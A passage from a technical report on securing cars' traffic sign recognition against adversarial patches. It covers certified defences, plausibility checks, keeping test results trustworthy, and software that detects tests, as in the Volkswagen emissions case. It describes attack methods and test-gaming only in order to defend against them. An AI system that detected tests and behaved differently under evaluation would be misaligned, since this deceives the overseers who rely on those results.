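Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass this check. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound. The network may well read other pictures correctly under attack, but this is not guaranteed.

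The width of the masks follows from the size of the patch and the step from one mask to the next:

Mask width = patch width + step − 1

In the example, the mask is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 columns wide. Smaller steps allow smaller masks, which hide less of the sign, but the network must process more pictures. On a general collection of pictures covering 1,000 kinds of object, Xiang and colleagues certified 62% of pictures with 36 masks, at 672 milliseconds per picture. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds and certified 44%. Both settings are too slow to process every frame at 30 frames a second, so the researchers suggest defending only some frames or processing the masked pictures in parallel.

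### Why speed limits are hard to certify

The example relied on the network still recognising a 30 sign with two masks on it. A dog is still recognisable when a mask hides one of its legs, but a speed limit depends on one or two digits in the middle of the sign. If a mask hides the 3, a 30 sign looks the same as a 50 or an 80.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 2,000 pictures from the German benchmark, assuming a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture and using 36 masks. A small, normally trained network misread about 3% of the signs when a single mask covered the edge of the picture, and 50% to 59% under each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed limit pictures passed the check.

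The researchers therefore trained the network on pictures that already had two masks on them, and placed the first mask near the centre more often than chance would. They left PatchCleanser itself unchanged, so the guarantee still holds. They compared the results for the small network and for the larger ResNet-50:

| | Small network, normal training | Small network, mask-aware | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, mask-aware |
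|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without PatchCleanser | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 1.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under actual patches, without PatchCleanser | 76.1% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy under actual patches, with PatchCleanser | 72.8% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

PatchCleanser made normally trained networks perform slightly worse against actual patches, because these networks could not recognize the masked signs. It clearly helped networks that had mask-aware training.

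But PatchCleanser also causes more errors on untampered signs, which are almost all the signs on ordinary roads. A ResNet-50 misread 0.8% of clean pictures without PatchCleanser and 6.3% with it, nearly eight times as many. Tracking a sign over many frames would correct some of these errors, but a carmaker would be accepting more everyday mistakes to prevent a rare attack.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Certifying a picture takes 666 passes through the network, one for each single mask and each pair of masks. Reading a sign takes between 36 and 666 passes. If one pass took a millisecond, the car would need between 0.04 and 0.67 seconds per picture.

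The paper gives no separate figure for speed limits after mask-aware training, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement applies to them. A certified accuracy of 60% means 1,200 of the 2,000 pictures, and these could all be among the 1,349 that show other signs. The training removed the large error under single central masks, so some speed limits probably pass. But each mask is almost a third as wide as the picture, and two side by side can hide most of the number. A network that still answers correctly may be using the edges of the digits, or a quirk of the collection that is absent on real roads.

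### What the certificate leaves out

If the sign fills the picture and is 60 centimetres wide, a patch covering 2.4% of it is a square of about 9 centimetres. The guarantee does not extend to anything larger, such as the bars in the LAMDA test, which covered 19% of the sign, or the reflective patch that worked at night, which covered about 6%.

The guarantee also assumes a single square patch. No mask of this size can cover a ring-shaped pattern like the one by Ji and colleagues. Engineers can add masks for other shapes or for two patches, but this lowers certified accuracy. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on 500 general pictures, it fell from 68% for a square covering 1% of the picture to 50% for any rectangle of that area, and to 46% for two such squares.

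PatchCleanser's guarantee also excludes shadows and coloured light, because they can affect the whole sign. It doesn't cover signs that the detector misses, because PatchCleanser protects only the classifier. It also doesn't protect against complete fake signs, which need no patch. If someone hangs up a good copy of an 80 sign, the network correctly reads it as 80 with or without masks.

Certified accuracy is also an average over labelled test pictures, so a car cannot use it to determine whether the sign ahead is protected.

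A certified guarantee also does not mean better results against ordinary attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors against a single patch, and the defences scored 68 to 71. The best uncertified programs scored more than 85 on the same pictures. For a carmaker today, mask-aware training is a promising research result, but checks outside the network are easier to justify.

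### Checking a reading against other evidence

These checks do not depend on how the network works, and each has its own blind spot:

| Check | Attack it catches | Attack it misses | Genuine sign it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across frames | A patch that works from only one angle | A poster that works along the whole approach | A sign that a lorry hides until the last moment |
| Size and position | A picture of a sign on the back of a van | A poster of the right size at the roadside | A sign on a moving roadworks vehicle |
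| Map | A fake 80 sign in a village | A hidden sign at new roadworks | The 30 sign at the same roadworks, which the map does not show |
| Second camera or depth sensor | A sign projected onto a tree | A poster on a flat board | A sign fixed flat to a tunnel wall |
| Projection detector | A sign projected onto a house | Anything printed | An electronic speed limit sign |

Requiring several frames to agree adds little work, because the car tracks signs anyway. But the fake 5 km/h signs made by Ma and colleagues would easily pass this check. On a sunny day, the detector they were designed to fool reported the sign in at least 94% of frames in every five-metre stretch, starting from 30 metres away. The car also cannot wait indefinitely for more frames. The European Commission requires speed assistance to determine a numerical limit no later than 2 seconds after the car passes the sign. At 50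 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time.

A car can estimate a sign's real size with a single camera, because it knows how far it has driven between two pictures:

Distance at the first picture = distance driven × second width ÷ (second width − first width)

If a sign grows from 40 to 80 pixels wide while the car drives 25 metres, it was 50 metres away at first. For the camera in the running example, 40 pixels at 50 metres means a sign 60 centimetres wide, which is plausible. A picture on a van travelling at the same speed as the car would not grow.

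Older systems did not check whether a sign was real. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a test in which researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree. The Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera, recognized them as real signs.

The map is the only check in the table that can expose a well-made poster of the right size on a garden wall, but it is also the most likely to be out of date. Etim proposes a related check that compares the sign with older street photographs of the same place. The network classifies the current picture and three past ones, and the system takes the majority result. This corrected all five shadow attacks in the test, although none of the five signs was a speed limit.

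Majority voting is risky for speed limits because authorities change them. If a village lowered its limit from 50 to 30 last month, a vote that included three old photographs of the sign would still return 50. Etim suggests a warning in such cases instead of a correction. The method also relies on the car's position not being falsified, as does any comparison with a map.

A second camera helps against attacks on one lens or sensor, but not against a patch on the sign, because both cameras will see it. A depth sensor can show whether there is a flat plate where the camera reports a sign. Some cars calculate depth from two cameras, and those calculations can also be wrong. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns such as stripes make objects seem closer or farther away than they are. Projecting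 a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. An ordinary fence can cause similar errors, so an odd depth reading is weak evidence of an attack.

A detector for projected signs can look for bricks or leaves showing through the sign, or for a missing plate or post. It also has to work in daylight, because *MobilBye* (2019) reports that projected signs fooled the same Mobileye camera at all hours of the day, though most often in the evening and at night.

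Combining the checks makes an attack harder because the attacker has to pass all of them, but it also wrongly rejects more genuine signs. If five checks each wrongly reject 2% of genuine signs, and do so independently, together they reject almost 10%. The car should therefore treat a failed check as a reason for doubt rather than discard the sign automatically.

### When the sources disagree

The car can respond to a disagreement in four main ways, and an attacker can try to provoke any of them:

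| Response | How an attacker could use it | How to limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old limit | Cause doubt about the 30 sign, so the car stays at 50 in the village | Let the old limit expire after a short distance |
| Choose the lower limit | Put up a fake 30 sign on a motorway | Slow down gently, and brake only if a second source agrees |
| Warn the driver | Cause so many warnings that the driver switches the system off | Give one quiet warning per place and record the rest |
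| Hand control back | Cause a disagreement just before a sharp bend | Give the driver time, and hold or reduce the speed until then |

Keeping the old limit is comfortable for the driver because the display stays steady, but it is also what someone who hides a sign wants. The old limit should expire sooner if the map shows that the car has entered a village.

Choosing the lower limit is safer in towns than on fast roads. If the camera reads 30 km/h on a motorway and the map lists 120, the car could slow by no more than 20 km/h until it detects another sign. At a gentle deceleration of 0.5 m/s², this takes about 11 seconds, which gives following drivers time to react. However, the car will also slow too little for a genuine emergency limit, so it has to alert the driver.

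Warnings do the least direct harm, but they leave the driver to sort out the problem. Xiang and colleagues criticise an earlier masking defence because it could only raise an alarm, so an attacker could trigger the alarm every time and prevent the defence from ever giving an answer. A quiet signal is often enough. The European Commission lets speed assistance show an assumed limit in some situations where it cannot determine the actual one, provided that a question mark appears next to the number. The failure warning light must stay off, because nothing is broken. Drivers would easily understand the same question mark when the camera and the map disagree.

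Handing control back to the driver makes little difference in a car with ordinary speed assistance, which the European Commission describes as an assisting function that leaves the driver in full control of the speed at all times. In a car that steers and brakes by itself, the driver may be looking elsewhere, so a sudden handover could be more dangerous than following the wrong speed limit.

No single response suits every case, so it makes sense to choose according to which mistake would do more harm. A reasonable rule is that one source alone may slow the car gently but may never speed it up or make it brake hard. Applied to the village and the roads around it, the rule gives these results:

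- The camera reads 80 and the map says 30. The car shows 30 with a question mark and does not accelerate. If the sign is a fake, it has achieved almost nothing. If it is genuine and the map is old, the driver presses the accelerator.
- The camera finds no sign and the map says 30. The car slows gently to 30, so a patch that hides the sign has no effect.
- The camera reads 30 at new roadworks and the map says 50. The car shows 30 with a question mark and slows gently. If the sign is a fake, the driver loses a little time or overrides the system.

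An attacker who knows the rule can still annoy drivers or slow traffic with a cheap poster. To make a car speed up, however, the attacker would have to falsify both the sign and the map at the same place, which requires going to the roadside and also breaking into the map data or the car's positioning system.

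## Keeping test equipment and test results trustworthy

A carmaker has to test these protections before relying on them, and anyone who can change the test can make a weak system look secure. Suppose someone replaces the altered pictures of the village's 30 km/h sign with clean ones. The car reads 30 every time, the testers report that it withstood the attack, and every car of that type goes on sale with the weakness. Tampering with the test can also hide an earlier attack. For example, an insider who planted a backdoor could delete the few test pictures that happen to contain its trigger.

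Honest mistakes can have the same effect, for example when an engineer loads last week's model file. Most of the measures below catch both.

### What each kind of test adds

Engineers test sign recognition in four main settings, and each gives an attacker new ways in:

| Setting | How the test works | Access points it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A computer draws a virtual village and feeds the pictures to a copy of the recognition software | Scenario files, virtual signs, user accounts, the copy of the software |
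| Test bench | Laboratory equipment feeds recorded or simulated signals to the real control unit | The bench computer and its network, the cable that replaces the camera, open debug ports |
| Proving ground | A real car drives past real signs on a closed site | The signs, the measuring equipment, wireless links, visitors, cars parked overnight |
| Public road | A prototype drives in ordinary traffic | The mobile data connection, passers-by, outside workshops, theft of the car |

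The test bench takes the place of the camera but cannot produce the real camera's authentication codes. Engineers therefore either switch off the control unit's check of those codes or make the unit trust the bench's own certificate. If they forget to undo the change, the finished car will accept pictures from a device inserted into the camera cable.

Bench computers have ordinary software flaws too. VeriStand, a program from the test equipment company NI, runs such benches. NI warned that versions up to the second quarter of 2024 did not check whether a user had permission to open projects or transfer files. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NI VeriStand ProjectServer Exposed Dangerous Method Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024), an attacker could run code on the computer remotely without logging in. NI gave a flaw in the program's data-logging server a severity score of 9.8 out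 of 10. An intruder who used that flaw could have changed results as the bench recorded them.

NI has fixed these flaws in newer versions. But a laboratory may put off upgrading during a test programme, because results from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable. It is therefore safer to keep benches off the office network and the internet, and to bring files in through a separate computer that checks them.

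### Tying a result to one build

A test result applies only to the build that produced it, meaning the exact combination of software, model and settings. This procedure links the two:

1. **Freeze the build.** The team stops changing the program, the model, the class list, the thresholds and the country settings, and gives the combination a number.
2. **Record the hashes.** A program calculates a hash for each file, and someone outside the development team signs the list. The list also covers the test pictures, the bench software and the pass marks, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
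3. **Verify the hashes on the device.** The control unit calculates them from the files it has actually loaded. Checking the files on an engineer's laptop is not enough.
4. **Run the test.** Development units often let engineers change settings in working memory while the software is running, so the check has to cover the values in use and take place again after the last run.
5. **Sign the logs.** Each log names the build, the device, the test set and the people present.
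6. **Compare the tested build with the one shipped.** Someone takes a car from the production line, reads out its hashes and compares them with the signed list.

In the running example, the file most likely to cause trouble is a small one. The confidence threshold is the score below which the car ignores a reading. Suppose the carmaker requires the car to accept at least 95 of 100 genuine 30 signs, and at most 5 of 100 altered signs that the network reads as 80. With invented figures, two thresholds might give these results:

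| Confidence threshold | Genuine 30 signs accepted | Altered signs accepted as 80 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97 of 100 | 22 of 100 | Fails on altered signs |
| 90% | 88 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Fails on genuine signs |

An engineer tests the genuine signs with the threshold at 70%, then raises it to 90% and tests the altered ones. The report shows 97 and 3, so the car appears to pass both tests, although it did not pass both at either threshold.

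The program and the model have not changed, so their hashes still match the signed list, but the hash of the settings file does not. If the frozen build had a threshold of 70%, the result for the altered signs is invalid and the team has to repeat that test. If the team decides to ship the car with 90% instead, it has to freeze a new build and repeat both tests.

### Signed logs

A signature on each log entry shows if someone later changes a number, but not if someone deletes the entry. The bench should therefore include the hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone removes run 14 of 20, the hash in run 15 no longer matches the entry before it. This does not reveal the removal of the last few runs, so the bench should also send each entry immediately to a separate computer that can add entries but not delete them.

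The log should record the start of every run, including those that engineers abandon. Otherwise a team could run a test 20 times and hand in only the best result with a valid signature.

A signature cannot prove that a measurement was correct, because an intruder who controls the test bench can make it sign false numbers. A cheap safeguard is a second recorder that the bench cannot access, such as a camera filming the car's display. An auditor can then check the signed results of a few runs against the video.

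### Comparing the tested car with the one on sale

Each car has its own keys and camera calibration, so some files in a production car will legitimately differ from those in the tested car. The signed list should name these files and set limits for their contents. Any other difference needs an explanation and usually a new test.

The approval rules are also meant to keep the tested and shipped versions the same. Under Italy's procedure, which follows an interpretation adopted at UNECE, the manufacturer's information should assure the authority that production cars will use the security measures it was shown. The manufacturer should also document who ran each test and why it chose those testers.

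Under the regulation, the authority may inspect the manufacturer's production checks at any time, but UNECE says it normally does so once every three years. A car could receive many software updates between two visits. The manufacturer has to report changes that affect the car's cybersecurity performance, but a new threshold could go unreported if the manufacturer doesn't recognise it as such a change. Automatically comparing hashes before every release would at least ensure that someone considers whether a change must be reported.

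### Custody of test images

Developers should not be able to train a model on the pictures used to test it. Suppose a model reads 90% of unfamiliar signs correctly, but 500 of the 2,000 test pictures were in its training data. If it reads all 500 correctly, its score rises to 92.5%, which means a quarter fewer errors on the test, although the car is no better at reading signs on the road.

The carmaker can prevent this by having a separate team store a test set that developers cannot open. The developers hand over a finished build and receive a score. They should not learn which pictures the model misread, and their attempts should be limited, because a team that tries 50 thresholds against the same set is slowly fitting the system to it. The separate team should replace the set after a few releases.

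Comparing hashes reveals exact copies of test images in the training data, but a cropped or resized copy has a different hash, so the custodians also need a program that searches for similar pictures. Dividing the data by place also helps, because two frames of the same sign taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training data and the other is in the sealed set, the test partly measures how well the model remembers its training images.

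Laboratories need to store pictures of attacked signs separately from training data. A model trained on correctly labelled attack pictures may learn to recognise those particular patches and pass the test, yet still fail against a new one. The laboratory may also poison its own model if the pictures are mislabelled, for example if a patched 30 sign is filed under "80" because the attack produced that answer.

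The other danger is that the test patches leave the laboratory. A patch that works in testing may also work on cars already in traffic, and anyone with the file can print it. The carmaker should encrypt the files, number the printed copies and destroy them after use. Photographs of the patches need the same care, since someone could reprint a patch from a good photograph.

Test cars can spread attack samples without anyone noticing. If a car on the proving ground passes a fake 80 speed limit sign and uploads its recordings as usual, the image may end up in the training data, or the false limit may end up in the map. Before each test, engineers should switch off these uploads or set the car to mark its recordings as test data.

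### Debug ports, test certificates and developer passwords

Testers need deeper access to a control unit than drivers do. They can use a debug port to read the network's scores, see which check rejected a sign and cause faults on purpose. A development certificate lets them load test software that the carmaker has not approved for sale, and developer passwords open functions that workshops never use.

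UNECE lists development access that remains in the finished car as a threat. An intruder with a leaked development certificate, for example, could load a false sign recognition model. But removing this access too early prevents testers from finding out why a car misread a sign.

A reasonable compromise is access that works on one device for a limited time:

1. The tester connects to the control unit, which sends its serial number and a new random number.
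2. The tester logs in to the carmaker's server and requests certain functions.
3. The server checks the tester's rights, records the request and signs a permit containing both numbers, the functions and the permitted duration.
4. The control unit checks the signature and opens only those functions. It closes them when the time is up or the unit restarts.

A stolen permit does not work on another car or in a later session on the same car. The control unit should measure the permit's duration with its own running timer, because someone could set back an ordinary clock.

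Prototypes on public roads should use different keys from production cars. If a thief steals a prototype and extracts its keys, production cars will still reject software signed with them.

Before sales begin, a tester has to check that the development access is gone. On a car from the production line, the tester tries to connect to every known debug port, log in with the old passwords, and install a harmless program signed with a development certificate on the control unit. Every attempt should fail. The tester should also read the list of certificates the unit trusts, because it may still include a development certificate that the tester didn't try.

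Closing the ports changes the build, so the team should do it before the final freeze. If a test needs the ports open, the team can run it on a development build and repeat the other tests on the version for sale. Some chips can close a port permanently, which is safest against intruders but makes faults in returned units harder to investigate.

### Suppliers, visiting laboratories and insiders

People outside the carmaker often need access to its development systems. In March 2025, intruders used an LG Electronics employee's login to enter Jaguar Land Rover's Jira server, where staff track tasks and software faults, according to Gal (2025) in *Jaguar Land Rover Breached by HELLCAT Ransomware Group Using Its Infostealer Playbook*. Malware had stolen the login from an infected computer. A few days later, a second intruder claimed to have taken more data with another LG login, stolen in 2021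 and still valid. Gal puts the second leak at an estimated 350 gigabytes. Gal's company, Hudson Rock, sells services that detect stolen logins, so it has an interest in such findings.

Cyber Daily's *Threat actor claims 700 files leaked from Jaguar Land Rover* quotes the first intruder as saying the leak contained about 700 internal documents, including development logs and source code. Such records could show an attacker which weaknesses engineers have found but not yet fixed.

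In September 2025, another cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its systems and "severely disrupted" production and sales, as Bloomberg's *Jaguar Land Rover Hit by Cyberattack That Roils Production* (2025) reports. The two incidents show that outsiders can get into a carmaker's systems, but neither is known to have involved altered test results, and there is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of attacks on the tests themselves. A carmaker might not notice or disclose such an attack.

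The 2021 login would have been useless if the account had expired or required a second proof of identity. A supplier's account should expire when the supplier's contract ends and give access only to the projects the supplier works on. If a supplier needs to operate a test bench remotely, an employee can approve each session, and a separate computer can record it.

A visiting laboratory may bring its own laptops, measuring devices and simulation models. NI describes a flaw in VeriStand that let a specially prepared model file run code on the test computer when a user opened it. The host should open such files on an isolated computer first, and reinstall the test bench's software from a trusted copy after the visit.

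As with training data, separating duties limits what insiders can do, so no one who can change the build should also approve its test results. A second team should repeat a random sample of the tests. If it repeats 10% of 200 tests, it has a 10% chance of catching a single falsified result, but an 89% chance of catching at least one if 20 results were falsified.

### Software that recognises a test

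All these measures assume that the carmaker wants an honest result. If the software behaves differently during a test, the result will be misleading even when the tested and shipped builds are identical and every hash and signature is correct.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of software distorting test results. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a penalty of $2.8 billion.

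Contag, Li and colleagues examined the software in *How They Did It*. Official tests prescribe the car's speed at every moment, so the distance it has covered at any given time is known in advance. The engine's control unit stored upper and lower limits for this distance, for up to seven test patterns. It used its test settings until the distance fell outside the limits for every pattern, then switched to its road settings. A version from 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which a driver hardly needs to turn when the car is on rollers.

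The researchers found a simpler method in the Fiat 500X. Its software reduced one form of exhaust cleaning 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time a typical European test would have been over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars detected tests.

Sign recognition software would have many clues that it is being tested. On a bench, the satellite position may stay fixed while the pictures show a moving road. On a proving ground, the position matches a known test site, and the signs are missing from the map. The software could then require more evidence before accepting a reading, and so resist patches that would fool it on ordinary roads. There is no well-documented case of sign recognition software doing this.

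The cause need not be fraud. A developer might add a bench mode that ignores missing sensors and forget to remove it, or a model trained on many pictures from one proving ground may read signs better there.

Inspecting the software can expose some of these tricks. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the stored distance limits and found possible test detection in 406 of 926 software files, mostly from Volkswagen Group cars. The program missed Fiat's timer because it searched only for distance limits. A neural network would be even harder to inspect, because what it has learned about test sites may be spread across millions of parameters.

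### Unannounced conditions and independent testers

Testers can also vary the conditions and see whether the car behaves differently. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests under conditions that cars meet in normal use, and reminded them that they must supply production cars on request. According to Daly and Krisher (2015), Volkswagen had used software to deceive the agency for seven years.

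*Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing* (Clairotte, Valverde and colleagues, 2018) describes a European method in which testers alter parts of the standard test and look for changes in emissions that have no apparent technical reason. A suspicious result does not prove cheating, but authorities can use it to decide where to test further, including on at least one similar car.

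For the 30 km/h sign, testers could change one clue at a time. On the bench, they could run the same pictures with a moving and a stationary satellite position, with and without a diagnostic device, and in a new order. They could also let the system run for an hour first, which would expose a timer like Fiat's. On the road, they could put the proving ground's sign on a closed village street at the same time of day. If the car reads it 98 times out of 100 on the proving ground and 80 out of 100 in the village, they should first rule out differences in light and background.

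Standard tests remain necessary because they let authorities treat manufacturers equally and compare cars. Unannounced tests should supplement them, and the manufacturer should not know the place, date or signs in advance. A manufacturer that supplies the test car can prepare it for the test, so an independent tester should buy or rent one as an ordinary customer and compare its software hashes with those of the approved build.

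## Testing security and safety together

Safety and security teams need to test the same build, with every protection switched on. A model that reads 99% of clean signs correctly can still fail in heavy rain or when there is an adversarial patch on the sign. Security checks can also make a car unsafe by delaying or discarding too many genuine signs, even if the car resists every known attack.

### What each test can show

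| Test | What engineers do | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Run the model on labelled pictures of ordinary signs | How rarely it misreads signs like these | Attacks, backdoors and unusual signs |
| Weather and damage | Add rain, glare, dirt or worn paint | How well it copes with each condition | Conditions nobody tried |
| Attack on the model | Search for patterns that cause a wrong reading | These attacks fail within stated limits | Better attacks, and the rest of the car |
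| Malformed input | Send damaged pictures, files and messages | The software handles these inputs safely | False data in the correct format |
| Penetration | Let specialists try to break into the control unit and network | The specialists found no way in | Ways in that they had no time to find |
| Full vehicle | Drive the car towards real signs | Camera, model, map and speed assistance work together | Rare errors, because the runs are few |

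The number of weather and damage tests grows quickly because conditions can occur together. BSI first examined such conditions in 2020, in a case study on traffic sign recognition. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera picture, from a misaligned lens to extreme temperatures. It sorts them into five groups and excludes impossible combinations, leaving 252 combinations within the groups. Combining factors across groups would give more than 80 million.

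They suggest tying each performance requirement to a stated set of conditions. For example, the car might have to read a 30 km/h sign from 50 metres away with light scratches on the lens and no other damage. If it fails, engineers know which conditions it cannot handle. But the list treats malicious attacks as a single factor that is either present or absent. This is too coarse for security testing, because the result depends on the kind of attack and how well the attacker has prepared it.

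A carmaker could use the four-level scale in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) to choose which attacks to test first. The scale runs from theoretical research to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. A reflective patch that fooled a production car would rank above an attack shown only in edited pictures.

Programs can generate many security tests, such as a settings file with a missing entry or a message with a speed limit of 999. *Project closure*, a report by the German research institute fortiss, describes a trial of automatic test generation on two security mechanisms in MotionWise, software that connects the programs in a car. The results suggest that engineers can find possible weaknesses with less effort this way, and can be more confident when they find none.

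### How the safety standards divide the work

ISO 26262 covers functional safety. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could control it. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and higher levels call for stricter methods. In the village example, ISO 26262 covers the case where a corroded connector leaves the old limit of 50 on the display.

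ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, including foreseeable misuse. It applies when low sun hides the 30 on a speed limit sign from the camera, or when a driver relies on the display without looking at the road signs.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in vehicles, which applies, for example, if the training data contained too few snow-covered signs. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the specification recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and altered copies of the training data.

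ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 leave most of the work on attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 26262 requires companies to keep their safety and cybersecurity teams in contact, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering security because it treats robustness as a safety property, and a network that makes errors when its input changes slightly is also easier to attack deliberately.

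Safety and security teams can share many tests even though their standards are separate. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) lists methods from ISO 26262 that BSI has adapted for AI, including stress tests and fault injection (deliberately causing faults). For example, flipping a bit in the model to imitate ageing memory also shows what an attacker could achieve by flipping it with a laser. Another method is error guessing, in which testers try inputs that have caused trouble before, much as a penetration tester would.

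### The audit by BSI, ZF and TÜViT

None of these standards sets a pass mark for a neural network that reads signs. BSI, the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT therefore tried to develop suitable requirements and test them in practice. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues describe the result in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*.

The 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, external monitoring, documentation and explanations of the model's decisions, but not privacy or fairness. Each has a rating for how strongly it is recommended at each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), so a carmaker can choose requirements to match the risk.

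The researchers compared ten driver-assistance functions and chose a traffic sign assistant for the first audit, mainly because it was simple to build and test. They rated its safety relevance as low because it only displays signs. They thought it might be classified as ASIL A if it also helped control the car's speed.

Their model was a ResNet-18 trained on the 43 sign classes of the German benchmark, without any altered training pictures. It read more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly. They tested only this classifier, not the detector that finds signs in a street scene, and applied three of the 50 requirements:

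| Requirement | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | More than 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.7%) | Failed |
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | More than 90% accuracy under a digital attack | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.4%) | Failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of the code, documentation and data | Three separate sets | Passed |
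| The model's decisions can be explained | Maps of the most influential areas in 60 pictures per class | The centre of the picture, where the sign is, mattered most | Passed |

The 78.7% accuracy in rain can be a serious problem if a car needs several readings to agree. Suppose it accepts a speed limit when at least 12 of the 15 readings in a half-second period agree. If errors are independent, it would accept the correct limit in 94% of periods with 90% accuracy per picture, but in only 60% with 78.7% accuracy. The car gets several such periods as it approaches a sign, but rain can also cause the same error in consecutive pictures.

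The digital attack was projected gradient descent, a white-box method that changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. The total change was limited to 0.3. If the colour values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, this is about 76 on the 0 to 255 scale, where adversarial training often uses a limit of 8. An undefended network often scores close to zero under such a strong attack, so a more thorough search might have lowered the result below 21%.

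An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the pixels in the car's camera images. Alagarswamy and colleagues point out that physical attacks are the greater threat and more important to test. Their result is good evidence that an undefended model is easy to fool, but it does not show how often a sticker would make a car misread a sign.

The two passes also offer limited reassurance. The model passed the explanation check but misread almost four fifths of the attacked pictures, so a model can rely on the right part of a picture and still be easy to fool. Like an accuracy test on clean pictures, the check would probably miss a backdoor.

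The researchers describe the 90% threshold and the rain settings as examples to demonstrate the procedure. Experts would have to justify both for a real car. The researchers also want to repeat the tests with real hardware, a more complete system and industry products.

### Results of the follow-up project

The partners planned to take these steps in a second project, AIMobilityAudit. B2B Cyber Security reported that ZF's AI Lab would carry it out for BSI by September 2024, again with TÜViT. The project was to test the requirements on two use cases, according to eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. Von Twickel said it also aimed to test existing countermeasures and produce a technical guideline for vehicle approval.

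The project's main known result is a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems, reported in *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy ADVISORI. The article also reports that large gaps remain in the standards. Its description of the process closely matches the title of BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which BSI submitted to the UN working party on automated vehicles in January 2025. There is little public evidence of how an industrial sign recognition system performed in the project.

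The UN has not yet turned this work into test rules. A year later, its group on AI in vehicles was still working on definitions and collecting use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*. BSI has since published a draft audit framework for AI in general and accepted comments on it until the end of August 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026). For now, carmakers have to choose and justify their own pass marks for sign recognition.

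### What a small number of runs proves

Carmakers also have to decide how many test runs are enough. TÜV SÜD, which sells testing services, says there are few established procedures for giving AI test results statistical weight.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

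p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, this gives 0.63. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs in one test series out of 20.

| Runs without a success | Upper limit for the true success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The study of four commercial cars on a parking deck tested each combination three times, so a combination that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to 63%.

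Showing that an attack's success rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a success. If the attack succeeds once, the testers need 473 runs in total to support the same claim. They should set the rule for extending the test before they start. Otherwise they could keep adding runs until the result looks good.

Frames from the same approach do not count as separate runs. A camera records 299 frames in ten seconds, but they all show the same sign in the same light. If each run takes two minutes, including the return to the start, 299 runs take about ten hours for one patch, one sign and one lighting condition.

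### Why an attacker can do better than the test

A result below 1% applies only to conditions like those in the test. For example, suppose a patch works 90% of the time when the sun is low behind the car and never works otherwise. If test runs are chosen at random and one in 200 has this light, the patch succeeds in 0.45% of all runs. The carmaker could correctly report a rate below 1%, but an attacker who waits for that light would succeed 90% of the time.

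The reflective patches described earlier are a real example. They do nothing in bright daylight, so 299 daytime runs would have found no problem.

Testers should search for the worst conditions before they measure anything. They can vary the pattern, light, distance and speed, using everything they know about the model. Once they have found the worst combination, they should measure its effect with new runs instead of using the search results, because that combination may have come out worst partly by chance.

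No search can cover every possible case. Testing one patch 299 times in each of the 252 camera conditions from Shahbeigi and colleagues would take more than 75,000 runs. The report should therefore state the limits of the search, such as the largest patch, the types of light and the time the testers spent.

### Where security measures and safety conflict

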